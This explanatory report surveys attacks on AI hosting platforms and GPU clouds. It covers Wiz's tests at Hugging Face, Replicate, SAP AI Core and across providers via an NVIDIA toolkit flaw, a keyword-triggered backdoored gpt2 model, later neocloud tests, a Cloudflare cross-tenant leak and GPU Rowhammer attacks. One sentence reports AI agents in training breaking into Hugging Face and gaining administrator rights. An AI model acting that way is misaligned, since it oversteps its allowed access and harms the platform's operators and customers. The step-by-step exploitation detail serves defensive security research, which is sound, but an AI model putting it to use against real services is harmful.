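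Wiz's researchers copied gpt2, a small public language model, and altered its pickle file so that loading it would give them a remote command line. They uploaded it to Hugging Face as a private model and requested a prediction. Hugging Face's infrastructure loaded the file, which gave the researchers a command line there. For convenience, they later made a version that answered normal prompts as usual but ran a command whenever the prompt contained a chosen keyword. Hugging Face already scanned pickle files and flagged dangerous ones, but it still let users run the flagged models.

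The code was running in a pod on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. On AWS, every virtual machine can query a metadata service, an internal address that supplies facts about the machine and temporary credentials for its AWS identity. A customer's pod should not be able to fetch those credentials, but this one could. Amazon's Kubernetes service accepts the identity as proof that the caller is one of the cluster's hosts, so the researchers could exchange it for a Kubernetes credential with a host's permissions. The exchange required the cluster's name. After several wrong guesses, they found it in a label on the virtual machines, which the same AWS identity could list.

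Using a host's permissions, the researchers listed the pods in the cluster and read their own pod's secrets (stored passwords and keys), which showed that they could move further. In Wiz's step-by-step account, the code never leaves the container, although Wiz refers to "container escape techniques". The researchers used the host's identity from inside the container, and the control plane handled their requests as if they came from the host.

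The researchers found a separate route through Spaces, where Hugging Face hosts customers' applications. The customer supplies a recipe for building a container image. Code in the finished application could reach very little, so the researchers moved theirs to a build step, which ran in a different environment. From there they could connect to an internal registry that stored many customers' images. The registry didn't restrict each build to its own images, so an attacker could have downloaded other customers' applications or overwritten them with altered ones.

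It is unclear how much of other customers' data the researchers opened. The April 2024 article says they "could gain" cross-tenant access, while Wiz's later summary and the abstract of their Black Hat talk, *Isolation or Hallucination* (2024), say they did gain it. In TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024), Hillai Ben-Sasson of Wiz says, "We accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts", a figure for all three platforms together. The original article is the most detailed of these sources. Its evidence consists of a list of pods, the secrets of the researchers' own pod and write access to the registry, and it doesn't show them opening another customer's model. "Accessed" probably means that they held credentials that would have let them open the artifacts.

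Hugging Face says it resolved all the issues related to the attack but doesn't list the fixes. Wiz had recommended requiring a login for the registry and limiting how many network hops a metadata reply can travel, so the reply reaches the host but not a pod. Hugging Face had recently adopted Wiz's scanning products, so neither company had much reason to write harshly about the other.

Hugging Face considered banning pickle files but decided against it because so many of its users depend on them. It kept the scanning and the warnings, tightened the isolation of the areas where models run, and urged users to move to Safetensors, a format that a Hugging Face developer created as a safe alternative to pickle.

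### Replicate: a neighbour's open connection

Customers of Replicate, another company that runs models for others, package each model as a container with a tool called Cog and upload the container. The researchers therefore didn't need a doctored model file. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes their test with a container of their own.

The researchers had root inside their container, but they were more tightly confined than at Hugging Face. The pod had no special privileges on the host and no credentials for the Kubernetes control plane. They did find an open network connection belonging to a program they couldn't see. Containers in the same pod share a network even when they can't see each other's processes, and this program was running in a second container. The connection carried unencrypted traffic to Redis, an in-memory database. By reading the traffic, the researchers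 worked out that Redis held a queue of requests from many customers.

Redis required a password, which the researchers couldn't find, but the neighbouring container had already logged in. Each end of a TCP connection identifies the other's packets by their addresses and a running count of the bytes sent. Anyone who can watch the traffic can see the count, and if they can also send raw packets, they can forge the next one. The researchers' container had permission to do both, so they inserted their own commands into the neighbour's session, and Redis ran them. Properly encrypting the connection would have prevented both the eavesdropping and the forgery.

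Each request in the queue contained the customer's prompt, some details about the customer, and an address to notify as the job progressed. To avoid touching a stranger's data, the researchers sent a request from a second account of their own. They injected a short script that took this request off the queue, changed the notification address to a server they controlled, and put the request back. Their server received the prompt and then the model's answer, and they showed that the server could also change the answer.

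This test is better evidence of cross-tenant access than the Hugging Face test because the researchers completed the attack from one account to another, on the queue that real customers were using at the time. Wiz concludes that an attacker could have read the prompts and results of every customer on the platform and queried their private models.

Wiz reported the problem in January 2024. It says that Replicate fixed the problem promptly and that no customer data was compromised, but it doesn't say what Replicate changed. Wiz later tried one of the NVIDIA toolkit flaws on Replicate as well.

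### SAP AI Core: one barrier with nothing behind it

The business software company SAP sells a service, AI Core, that companies use to train and run models on their own data. To fetch that data, the service stores the keys to customers' accounts at AWS, Azure and elsewhere. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how researchers started as a customer with basic permissions and submitted a normal training job, which SAP ran as a pod.

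SAP had prepared for hostile code. A proxy called Istio ran beside the customer's container and blocked most network traffic. An admission controller, which checks the settings of each new pod, refused dangerous requests such as running as root. But it let two risky settings through:

- A customer could make the container share its view of running processes with the proxy. This gave the researchers a credential for the central server that configures the cluster's proxies.
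- A customer could run the container under any user ID except root's. Istio's traffic rules have to exempt the proxy itself, which they recognise by its user ID, 1337. The researchers chose 1337, and the rules stopped applying to them.

They could now scan the internal network, where several services required no password. A log server returned its configuration, including AWS keys to the storage that held its logs. (SAP says the logs from its own services weren't sensitive.) Six shared file systems, open to anyone who could connect, held code and training data in folders labelled by customer ID.

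The worst exposure was Tiller, a program that the package manager Helm used to install software on Kubernetes clusters. Helm's developers had dropped it from their next major version in 2019, partly because of its broad permissions. SAP's copy accepted commands from anyone on the internal network. The researchers got keys from it that let them read and change SAP's internal stores of images and software packages. They then used it to install a pod with administrator rights over the whole cluster.

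An administrator could read every customer's stored secrets. Wiz shows this with the keys from its own account, which were returned in plain text. A criminal who stole other customers' keys could have entered those companies' AWS accounts, and a patch from SAP would not have shut the criminal out. The researchers listed the names of other customers' folders, but Wiz says no customer data was compromised.

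SAP needed two attempts to fix the problems. Wiz reported its findings on 25 January 2024, and on 16 February SAP fixed the first vulnerability and replaced the exposed keys. Twelve days later the researchers got around the fix with two new vulnerabilities. SAP had fixed everything by 15 May. Wiz attributes the damage to an internal network that was "perceived as trusted". It argues that getting past Istio would have been a minor incident if the services behind it had required passwords.

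### Customers' code inside a trusted network

All three platforms ran customers' code, and they had little choice. The Safetensors format avoids this when a model consists only of weights, but it doesn't help a service like Replicate, where customers upload containers, or SAP AI Core, where they submit training jobs, which are programs.

The platforms could choose what that code was able to reach. Hugging Face's metadata service and image registry accepted requests from a customer's code because of where they came from on the network, as did SAP's file systems and Tiller. Replicate's Redis server required a password, but it relied on the internal network to protect sessions after login. Relying on the internal network this way is common outside AI too. SecurityWeek quotes Wiz as saying that authentication on Redis servers in general "may not be prioritized" on internal networks.

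Several of these weaknesses came from default settings. Wiz had seen the open metadata service so often on Amazon's Kubernetes that it had already included the technique in a public training exercise. Tiller accepts commands without a password by default. A small company that builds a platform from standard parts can therefore end up with the same weaknesses.

The published accounts of these three tests don't show the researchers breaking the container itself. Ami Luttwak, a co-founder of Wiz, told TechTarget that containers are not a secure enough barrier between tenants. He may be right, but the tests are weak support for that claim. If SAP had run each customer's pod in its own virtual machine, its file systems would still have been open to anyone on the network. Providers need both stronger isolation for customer code and passwords on internal services, because the two protect against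 different attacks.

Since 2024, hosts have put much of their effort into recognising malicious models. In October 2025, Google's malware-scanning service, VirusTotal (2025), announced a collaboration with Hugging Face. Scanning helps people who download models from strangers, but it misses some malicious files. Cybersecurity Help's *Malicious ML models exploit Pickle serialization flaw to evade detection* describes two models on Hugging Face that got past scanners because they were compressed in an unexpected format. Fickling, a tool from the security firm Trail of Bits, instead blocks everything in a pickle file that isn't on a list of safe operations. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) still called the use of pickle files a pervasive security issue.

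An attacker may also be able to get a model deployed without having an account on the target platform. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that some cloud catalogues fetch models from Hugging Face by name alone. If a model's owner has deleted their Hugging Face account, someone else can register the abandoned name and put a malicious model at the same address, which the catalogue may then deploy.

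### Tests at other hosts since

*Beyond Prompt Injection*, an undated account by the security testing firm Praetorian, describes an attack much like those in the Wiz cases. Praetorian's testers signed up for a free trial on an unnamed AI platform and deployed a model that fetched code from a web address in the request and ran it. From the model's container, they could reach the provider's internal services and databases. Praetorian doesn't report reaching another customer's data, and nobody else can check the account without the platform's name.

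The largest set of later tests comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates GPU clouds. Between April and July 2026, its staff tested 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth. The most serious case in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) is a provider that used vCluster, software that gives each tenant what looks like a private Kubernetes cluster inside a larger one. The developers of vCluster recommend separate machines for each tenant, but this provider put several tenants on the same machines. The testers could see the names of other tenants' workspaces and details of the underlying machines. Much of the software was more than two years out of date, the network rules didn't properly separate tenants, and the kubelet on every host was reachable from the public internet.

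The testers identified three possible ways to run code as another tenant and built one in an afternoon. It worked against a second tenant account that the provider had given them to attack. One of the real tenants on that cluster was a company that sells access to open AI models. Its users had never rented a GPU or heard of the provider, but an attacker on the cluster could have read their prompts and might have altered the replies. If the attacker had put commands in those replies, a coding assistant that executes commands from a model would have run them on the user's computer. The provider fixed the cluster after several months of reminders, mainly by upgrading vCluster.

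Another provider exposed its tenants' measurements through a monitoring page. Each tenant's page displayed only that tenant's figures, but the key the page used to fetch them could read everyone's. The testers used the key to see measurements from banks, telephone companies, research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The measurements recorded activity, such as how busy the GPUs were and what projects were called, but did not include the tenants' models or files. The provider patched the problem within a week.

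Nanos and colleagues also found faults that affect customers who rent whole servers. InfiniBand, a fast network that links the servers in a GPU cluster, uses partition keys to control which machines can communicate. One provider had set up a private partition for its tenant but left the default partition active, and a routine query returned 532 names of machines and endpoints, including some that belonged to other customers. The testers did not investigate further. In a second cluster, their own four servers couldn't reach one another properly, yet they could find 80 machines on the network. The provider explained that it had rushed to hand over the cluster before commissioning was complete.

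Another fault involves the programmable network cards that separate tenants' networks. Each card is a small computer with its own operating system. NVIDIA's default setting lets anyone with root on the server get into the card, and a customer who rents the whole server has root. The testers found this access open on at least one host. They didn't try to attack other tenants through it. However, if a customer altered the card's software, the changes could still be there for the next customer, because wiping the server doesn't wipe the card.

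Neither set of tests shows how common such faults are. Wiz published three successes, and it is unclear how many other platforms its researchers failed to break. SemiAnalysis says how many providers it tested but describes individual cases without counting how often each fault occurred, so the "most" in its title is an impression. SemiAnalysis also sells research and promotes its ratings with articles like this one. Still, the providers confirmed the repairs or the testers checked them, so each test is good evidence that a route was open on a live service when the researchers used it.

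### A leak without an attacker, and two break-ins

In late summer 2026, customers of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, received pieces of one another's prompts without anyone running hostile code. Cloudflare's Workers AI service hosts models to which customers send only text. *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains how one of these models, GLM-5.3, leaked the prompts.

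As a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results in a KV (key-value) cache, which it uses while writing its answer. Cloudflare used one group of GPUs to read prompts and fill the cache, and another to write the answers. To save time, the software writes the next customer's data over the last one's without first erasing the cache's memory. Cloudflare had set the model to accept prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens (fragments of words), but the cache on the reading side had room for only 681,280. Cloudflare's engineers knew about the gap and assumed that SGLang, the open-source program running the model, would reject any prompt too long for the cache.

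Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes the leak to this mismatch and to a bug it triggered in SGLang. SGLang apparently accepted the long prompts without having room for all of them. Part of the memory still held old data, so the model treated other customers' text as part of the prompt. Between 27 August and 9 September, 155 responses contained such text. Gadi Evron of the security company Knostic reported the leak through Cloudflare's bug bounty. *Chez Cloudflare, un modèle d’IA a renvoyé à certains clients le contenu* (Baba Aissa, 2026) dates the report to 8 September, so Cloudflare fixed the problem within about a day.

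Giving each customer a separate virtual machine wouldn't have been a simple fix here, because customers of such a service share the running model itself. This leak also sent real customers' text to other people, whereas Wiz's researchers mostly attacked their own accounts in their tests.

Wiz's tests couldn't show whether criminals had used the routes it found. In June 2024, two months after Wiz published its Hugging Face findings, Hugging Face noticed suspicious activity in Spaces and had to reset keys and tokens. TechTarget reports the incident but doesn't connect it with either of Wiz's routes. According to Nanos and colleagues, AI agents that OpenAI was training broke into Hugging Face through its dataset service in July 2026 and gained administrator rights on several clusters.

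Criminals do attack such companies. Fireworks, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two intrusions in October 2026, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). In the first, a financially motivated group stole account and billing information along with customers' secrets. In the second, intruders reached Fireworks' development machines by attacking the outside cloud provider that hosted them, then ran a program there that exposed more customer data. A test that started from an ordinary Fireworks customer account could easily have missed the second intrusion because it began at a supplier.

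## One flaw tried on more than ten cloud providers

Wiz's researchers got into Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP by different routes, so those tests are a poor basis for comparing the three. CVE-2024-0132, the toolkit flaw that lets a malicious image mount the host's files inside a container, allowed a fairer comparison. The same image would work on any service that used the toolkit in legacy mode and let customers supply a container. Hillai Ben-Sasson and Andres Riancho of Wiz ran it on one service after another. According to an online summary of their talk *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), they compromised more than ten providers. They have described three of them: Azure Container Instances, Replicate and DigitalOcean's Paperspace.

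The project grew out of the earlier tests. Wiz says its researchers had noticed that AI services tended to run different customers' containers on the same GPU, and wondered whether the GPU itself might leak one customer's models or prompts to another. They dropped that question when they saw how many possible ways there were to attack the toolkit.

Wiz hasn't published the dates of the provider tests. In their slides, Ben-Sasson and Riancho call the flaw a zero-day, meaning that no patch existed when they used it, so the tests probably took place before NVIDIA released its first patch on 26 September 2024. The results therefore don't show which providers patch quickly, but they give some idea of what an attacker finds after escaping a container. In all three published cases, the researchers began by running the exploit as a standard customer workload, according to Ben-Sasson and Riancho's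 abstract.

### Azure: an escape that led nowhere

Azure Container Instances (ACI) is a Microsoft service that runs containers without customers having to manage machines. Customers could request GPUs, which came with NVIDIA drivers and container runtimes preinstalled, according to Microsoft's documentation. The toolkit escape worked on ACI, but it didn't give the researchers access to any other customer's data. They describe the impact as minor in their abstract.

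Unit 42's *Finding Azurescape*, from 2021, is the fullest public description of the infrastructure under ACI's containers. It reported that ACI ran each customer's container on a separate VM, and that these VMs were nodes in a larger Kubernetes cluster. If the GPU version still worked that way in 2024, Wiz's escape led to a VM that held no other customer's containers.

Unit 42 found a way out of a VM that held only its own container on Azure Container Instances (ACI). ACI was running a copy of runc from October 2016, and the researchers first escaped the container through a flaw that had been public since 2019. The VM's credentials let them list about 100 customer pods and 120 hosts in the cluster, but their requests to neighbouring hosts timed out, probably because of a firewall.

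ACI customers can run a command inside their own container from outside, and a Microsoft component called the bridge delivers the command to the host. The bridge also sent its own access token with each command, though the host didn't need it. The researchers already controlled the host, so they requested a command in their own container and read the token when it arrived. The token let them run commands in any pod, including the one that contained the API server, the central part of the Kubernetes control plane. Running commands there gave them full control over every customer's containers in that cluster.

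Microsoft stopped sending the token. Unit 42 then found that the bridge looked up the host's address in a record that the host could edit, and Unit 42 used this to redirect a command to the API server. Microsoft closed that route too. Microsoft (2021) said its investigation had found no unauthorized access to customer data, and it notified customers whose containers had been on the same clusters as the researchers'. Microsoft had therefore closed two ways around the VM boundary before Wiz tried the toolkit escape, which may partly explain why Wiz got no further.

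Researchers later used other flaws to break tenant isolation in the same service. According to Black Hat's *Lost in Normalization* (2026), they started from a single isolated container in the GPU version of ACI and found that a configuration mistake exposed the image of a sensitive internal component. They studied its code, found two new flaws and used them to steal the credentials for other tenants' private image registries. They also gained permission to write to a registry that ACI used in production, which might have let an attacker plant altered versions of official images. *Push-Pull-Pwn* (2026), a talk by two Wiz researchers, seems to cover the same attack. According to its summary, a proxy failed to block a request with backslashes in the address, which gave the researchers cross-tenant access to the cluster.

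Microsoft retired the GPU version on 14 July 2025, according to a notice on its page *Deploy container instances that use GPU resources*. The notice gives no reason, but the Black Hat abstract places the retirement shortly after the researchers disclosed the flaws they had found. If the abstract is right, the service was either already broken when Ben-Sasson and Riancho presented Azure as their good example on 1 July, or was broken within the next two weeks.

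### Replicate: the password to the queue

Wiz had already reported one route to Replicate's Redis queue in January 2024. Its researchers couldn't find the password, so they hijacked a neighbouring container's connection.

This time they packaged the toolkit exploit as a model, uploaded it and got access to the host's file system. They looked first in /proc, a directory where Linux lists details of every running process, often including the settings it started with. Their slides show the Redis password next, so it was probably among those settings. With it, they could log in to the central database directly.

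As in the earlier test, an attacker could read prompts and answers or interfere with them. A queue like this one serves every customer but holds only work in progress, so an attacker could see what customers are sending at the time but wouldn't get the stored models.

Replicate's security staff noticed the intrusion. In their abstract, the researchers mention a case in which moving beyond the first machine "triggered blue teamers" (a company's defenders), and the talk summary identifies that case as Replicate. The summary also describes the data exposure as limited. It's unclear whether the defenders limited it by cutting the researchers off, or whether Replicate had made the queue less revealing after January. It's also unclear how long the defenders took. They had an unusual advantage because the same researchers had attacked the same queue earlier that year. A provider without that experience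 might not have been watching it.

Wiz made a stronger claim in July 2025, naming Replicate and DigitalOcean as services where container escapes had "allowed access to sensitive customer data". Both descriptions can be accurate if the access was real but brief.

### DigitalOcean: credentials for the whole cluster

Paperspace, DigitalOcean's GPU cloud, is the closest of the three services to what a neocloud sells. The researchers again ran a malicious container and read the host's files, which included credentials for the Kubernetes cluster. They used these to list the cluster's machines and got 727 lines of output. Kubernetes normally prints a heading first, so the cluster probably had 726 hosts.

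The researchers' diagram of the attack shows the credentials giving access to customers' models, source code and secrets. The summary of the talk describes this as a full compromise of the service, with access to all tenants' data.

The researchers' slides show less than this. Apart from the count of machines, they contain two lookups, one of a pod running Riancho's own test image and one of a registry secret that apparently belonged to it. Listing 726 hosts doesn't prove a takeover, since Unit 42 could also list pods and hosts in ACI with a host's credentials, and those gave it no control over its neighbours. But Ben-Sasson and Riancho describe the credentials as strong, and they had good reason not to put a real customer's secret on a slide. They are probably right about what they could have reached, though outsiders can't check this.

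Wiz may have known about DigitalOcean's weakness when it first announced the flaw in September 2024. Wiz said in its article that an attacker could escape a container, use the host's secrets against the provider's control systems and obtain other customers' source code, data and secrets. It presented this as hypothetical, but the steps almost exactly match what the researchers later reported from DigitalOcean. The talk that named the company came nine months after the article.

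### The three results side by side

| | Azure Container Instances | Replicate | DigitalOcean Paperspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the escape reached | The host, probably a VM with no other customer on it | The host's files and process details | The host's files |
| What stood behind the container | Probably one VM per customer, within a shared cluster | A password on the central queue | No further barrier reported |
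| Useful credentials on the host | None reported | Redis password | Kubernetes credentials with wide permissions |
| Did the provider notice? | Not reported | Yes | Not reported |
| Other customers' data within reach | None | Prompts and answers in the queue (the summary of the talk calls the exposure limited) | Models, source code and secrets |

In the abstract for a repeat of the talk, SecTor's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), Ben-Sasson and Riancho attribute these differences to the providers' architecture and security practices, not to the flaw. Since the flaw was the same everywhere, the differences must come from either what the providers had built or how hard the researchers tried. The details of the attacks give some idea of which parts of the architecture mattered.

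At both Replicate and DigitalOcean, the researchers got beyond the host by using a credential they found on it. Neither attack depended on reading other customers' files on a shared disk. A VM for each customer would have hidden those files, but it wouldn't have stopped either attack if Replicate had left the same Redis password in every VM, or DigitalOcean the same Kubernetes credentials. ACI did give each customer a VM, and Unit 42 still broke its isolation using a single token with excessive permissions.

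The most likely reason the three outcomes differed is therefore how much access the host's credentials gave. A host needs some credential to fetch its work, but a provider can issue one that gives access only to the jobs assigned to that host. If each customer also had their own VM, an attacker who escaped a container would reach only their own work and jobs. Azure's result in the toolkit test is consistent with this design, though Microsoft hasn't published what credentials the GPU hosts held.

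Wiz's slides emphasize isolation, advising providers not to rely on containers alone and to add virtualization or a safer container technology such as gVisor. The advice is reasonable, although Wiz had found that this flaw also worked against gVisor. A small provider that followed it but left a powerful credential on each host could still end up like DigitalOcean.

Separate clusters limit what an attacker can reach with one stolen credential. Unit 42 estimated that Microsoft ran a few dozen ACI clusters in each location, and the one Unit 42 took over held about 100 customer pods. DigitalOcean's cluster had several times as many hosts. Separation mostly slows attackers down, however, because they can keep renting containers until one lands on another cluster, and Unit 42's containers landed on several.

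Monitoring is the hardest of these measures to judge because it has only one reported success. How much it helps depends on what the attacker has found. An attacker reading a live queue loses access to new requests as soon as defenders cut the connection. Stolen secrets still work after that, so defenders at DigitalOcean would have had much less time to prevent lasting harm.

### How many providers were vulnerable?

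Most of the published accounts don't give the number of providers. "More than ten" comes from a third-party summary of the talk and doesn't appear in the researchers' abstracts or Black Hat slides. According to the abstract of Black Hat's *Breaking Out of The AI Cage* (2025), the researchers tested "all major AI platforms" and found every one susceptible. Wiz's technical article of February 2025 mentions only "multiple" vulnerable providers. If both talks are accurate, Wiz tested more than ten services and the escape worked on all of them. But Wiz hasn't published a list, so readers can't check whether "all major" includes Amazon and Google, or whether any small GPU company was tested.

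According to the headline of Wiz's first article, the flaw affected over 35% of cloud environments. That figure covers the environments of companies that use the cloud, many of which run only their own software, so it doesn't measure how many providers could leak one customer's data to another.

The flaw affected the toolkit's default configuration, which makes a perfect success rate less surprising. If the escape did work everywhere, none of the services tested was relying on CDI, which would have prevented it. This is good evidence that the industry depended on the same software, and that a single flaw in it could let an attacker escape a container at many companies at once.

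The number of providers where the escape exposed other customers is much less certain. The summary of the talk lists Azure among the compromised providers even though the researchers reached no other customer's data there, so "compromised" can mean just that the container failed. The Black Hat abstract claims proof of cross-tenant access only "in some cases", two of which are Replicate and DigitalOcean. There may be at least one more, because Wiz's February article refers to "some cases" in which the researchers could fully compromise a cluster shared by several tenants, and DigitalOcean is the only one of the three named services that fits that description.

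### What the comparison can support

Ben-Sasson and Riancho picked three cases that ended differently, so we don't know how often each outcome occurred. The published accounts are consistent with the other seven or more providers all stopping the attack at the host, as Azure did, or all losing their whole cluster. The selection also changed with the audience. The Black Hat slides cover Replicate and DigitalOcean, where the attack reached customer data, and leave out Azure, where it didn't.

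The accounts also omit how long the researchers spent on each service, what they tried after the escape and why they stopped. These omissions matter most for Azure, where the failure to reach other customers could mean that the design was strong or that the researchers moved on to an easier target. The later attack on the same service makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. According to the SecTor abstract, the talk would show how a well-isolated environment can resist even unknown flaws. ACI resisted this flaw but not the set used in the later attack.

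Azure's result does not apply to all of Microsoft's cloud either. In *CUDA de Grâce*, Palmiotti and Lovejoy report that they used a flaw in NVIDIA's GPU driver to escape a container in a live Azure AI environment and take over the host.

Wiz has a commercial interest in alarming results, and its articles on the toolkit tell customers how to look for vulnerable machines with its products. The Hacker News (2025) describes Wiz as owned by Google, which competes with Microsoft and DigitalOcean for cloud customers. There's little sign that this skewed the choice of cases. The researchers gave their best result to Microsoft, and Wiz reported that the flaw affected gVisor, which is Google's software. The commercial interest is a better reason to distrust broad phrases such as "the entire cloud ecosystem" than to distrust specific findings about named companies, which those companies could contradict.

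NVIDIA thanked Wiz for helping to identify the flaw. According to the slides, Wiz reported every issue to the vendor concerned and worked with the security teams of NVIDIA, Replicate and DigitalOcean on the fixes. Neither Replicate nor DigitalOcean appears to have published its own account of the test or disputed Wiz's. Microsoft's statement that it found no unauthorized access is about Unit 42's attack in 2021, not Wiz's test. Paperspace customers from 2024 therefore have no public assurance from DigitalOcean that Wiz was the first to find those credentials. Customers of the unnamed providers don't know that their provider was among those tested.

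Repeating the test with one of the later toolkit flaws would show which providers had changed their design rather than just updated the toolkit, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

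## Laboratory attacks through a shared GPU

University groups have tested whether the GPU itself can leak one customer's data to another, a question that Wiz's researchers set aside. The groups' attacks need no flaw in the container software. An ordinary customer runs a GPU program that disturbs or observes another customer's program through hardware that both use. The groups worked on machines they owned or had rented and generally played both attacker and victim, so their results show what the hardware allows but are not evidence that anyone has done this to a real customer.

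### Flipping bits in GPU memory

GPU memory holds each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. To read a bit, the chip must activate its whole row, which drains a little charge from the rows beside it. The chip restores every row's charge about 30 times a second. If a program activates one row often enough before the next restore, bits in a neighboring row can flip. This attack, called Rowhammer, has worked on ordinary computer memory for more than a decade, and the attacker needs no permission to access the row that changes.

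In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory. NVIDIA doesn't disclose which addresses lie in the same bank (a block of rows), so the researchers worked it out by timing memory accesses, since switching between two rows of one bank takes longer. GPU memory also takes about four times as long to respond as a processor's memory, so they hammered from many threads at once. The memory chips have a defence that detects busy rows and refreshes their neighbours early, which the researchers overwhelmed with decoy rows.

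The attack produced eight bit flips across four memory banks, with error correction off. A single flip in the top exponent bit of a model weight changed its value enough to reduce accuracy by 56% to 80% across five image-recognition models. The attack scenario assumes that attacker and victim take turns on one GPU through time-slicing. The attacker finds rows prone to bit flips in their own memory, then frees that memory in the hope that the victim's model will be placed there. The attacker can sabotage the model this way but can't steal it.

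Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, checked whether that one card was unusual. They flipped bits on 16 of 17 A6000s, but on none of eight newer RTX 6000 Ada cards. They also identified the two rows on either side of a victim row and hammered both, which raised the average from two flips per bank in GPUHammer to 129.

### From one flipped bit to the host

A page table records which piece of physical memory each of a program's addresses refers to. Programs that time-slice a GPU share all its memory, and their page tables should keep them from accessing one another's data. NVIDIA's driver stores these tables in the GPU's own memory, where Rowhammer can flip bits in them. If a flipped bit makes an entry in one of the attacker's page tables point to another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker can rewrite that second table and use it to read or change anything in the GPU's memory.

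The difficulty is getting a page table into a row with a weak cell. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that the driver puts page tables in 2 MB blocks. The first block is far from users' data, but once it fills up, the driver takes the next from the same pool of memory that programs use. Filling a block in the obvious way would take about 256 GB, more than five times what an A6000 has. The researchers needed only 1 GB because they made the driver use smaller pages. They then kept the GPU's memory almost full, so that creating a new block pushed some data out to the host. They could tell from the delay when this was happening, and they could place the block on the weak row by choosing which memory to free.

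The researchers tested the attack on an A6000 GPU with error correction off, where different users' processes took turns running. They stole secret keys from an NVIDIA encryption library during a key exchange and copied a language model's weights. They also altered a single branch in the code of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, which cut models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero.

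The attack can go further because a page-table entry can refer to the host's memory as well as the GPU's. Hu and colleagues used this to read and write all of the host's memory from a GPU program. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes another attack, GeForge, which opened a root command line on a host with an RTX 3060. Both attacks needed the host's IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach, to be switched off. GPUBreach got root with the IOMMU on. The GPU must still be able to write to some of the driver's memory, and Lin and colleagues corrupted data there that the driver trusted, which made the driver itself write to the wrong parts of the kernel.

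### Error correction helps, but less than NVIDIA first suggested

NVIDIA first advised turning on error correction (ECC), as TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported in July 2025. On these cards, ECC appears to keep one byte of check data for every 16 bytes. It repairs a single flipped bit in those 16 bytes and detects two. This was good advice against the attacks of the time, which produced so few flips that two almost never fell in the same 16 bytes.

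ECC can slow these cards by up to 10% and takes about 6% of their memory, so some providers leave it off. The GPUBreach team found two cloud services that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. When some of the same researchers later rented cards for another study, the provider didn't let them turn it on.

In *GPUThor* (2026), Lin, Qu and colleagues greatly increased the number of bit flips. They found that the GPU merges repeated requests for a row when they come from the same group of threads, so they spread the requests over several groups and different parts of the row. The memory's defence acts only about once in every 72 refresh intervals, and they built longer patterns to evade it. With ECC off, four models of card gave between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in GPUHammer. The attack took about a minute to gain root access.

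With flips this dense, two or three sometimes fall within the same 16 bytes. The researchers' own A6000 was the only card on which they ran the attack with ECC enabled. In four of its banks, they recorded 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't repair. Each such error stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. An attacker could cause about one an hour, which the researchers estimate would put the machine out of service for nearly a quarter of the time. On a time-sliced card, the other customers would lose their work too.

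They also recorded one triple flip. ECC treated it as a single error and "repaired" the wrong bit, so the program continued with corrupted data. This gave them root on the host even with the IOMMU on. The detected errors could also lead to root, because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error and the attack takes less than one millisecond. That version required the IOMMU to be off.

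The GPUThor paper shows the attack getting root with ECC on for only the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) says it did so on all four cards. The researchers had the card to themselves and spent about four days looking for usable errors. The attack relies on predicting exactly where the driver will place things in memory, and another tenant's programs could make those predictions wrong. So it's still unproven that a tenant could get root this way on a busy shared card with ECC on.

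All the cards in the table below use GDDR6 memory, and the attacker always starts as an ordinary user who can run GPU programs.

| Attack | Cards | ECC | Sharing of the GPU | Result | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | One A6000 | Off | Time-slicing assumed | Ruined models' accuracy | 8 flips in about 30 hours |
| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 A6000s | Off | Not needed | Access to all host memory, with the IOMMU off | 1 to 20 flips an hour, depending on the card |
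| GPUBreach | A6000 | Off | Time-slicing | Stolen keys and weights, root on the host | About 22 hours when the GPUThor team reran it with GPUHammer's pattern |
| GPUThor | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Off | Not needed | Root on the host | 0.6 to 1.2 minutes |
| GPUThor | A6000 | On | None, single user | Root on the host | About 4 days of preparation, then under 2 minutes |

NVIDIA issued new guidance on 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), a US consortium that pools computers for research, passed it on to its members. NVIDIA now recommends ECC and the IOMMU together, suggests data-centre products where customers need more assurance, and tells operators to watch for memory errors and review how they share GPUs. It has assigned no CVE number, and a driver update can't fully fix the problem because the weakness is in the memory chips. GPUThor found that the counter of corrected errors largely stops after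 a few thousand, so an operator who checks it only occasionally could miss how severe the problem had become.

### What MIG leaves shared

MIG divides the GPU's caches and memory banks between tenants, while time-slicing and MPS do not. According to *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022), each MIG instance gets its own ports on the chip's internal network, L2 cache banks, memory controllers, and memory buses. This should make Rowhammer between instances much harder, because the attacker has to hammer rows in the same memory bank as the victim's, but that is an inference. The GPUBreach team did not test MIG because it is mainly a feature of server GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), on which no one had demonstrated GPU Rowhammer.

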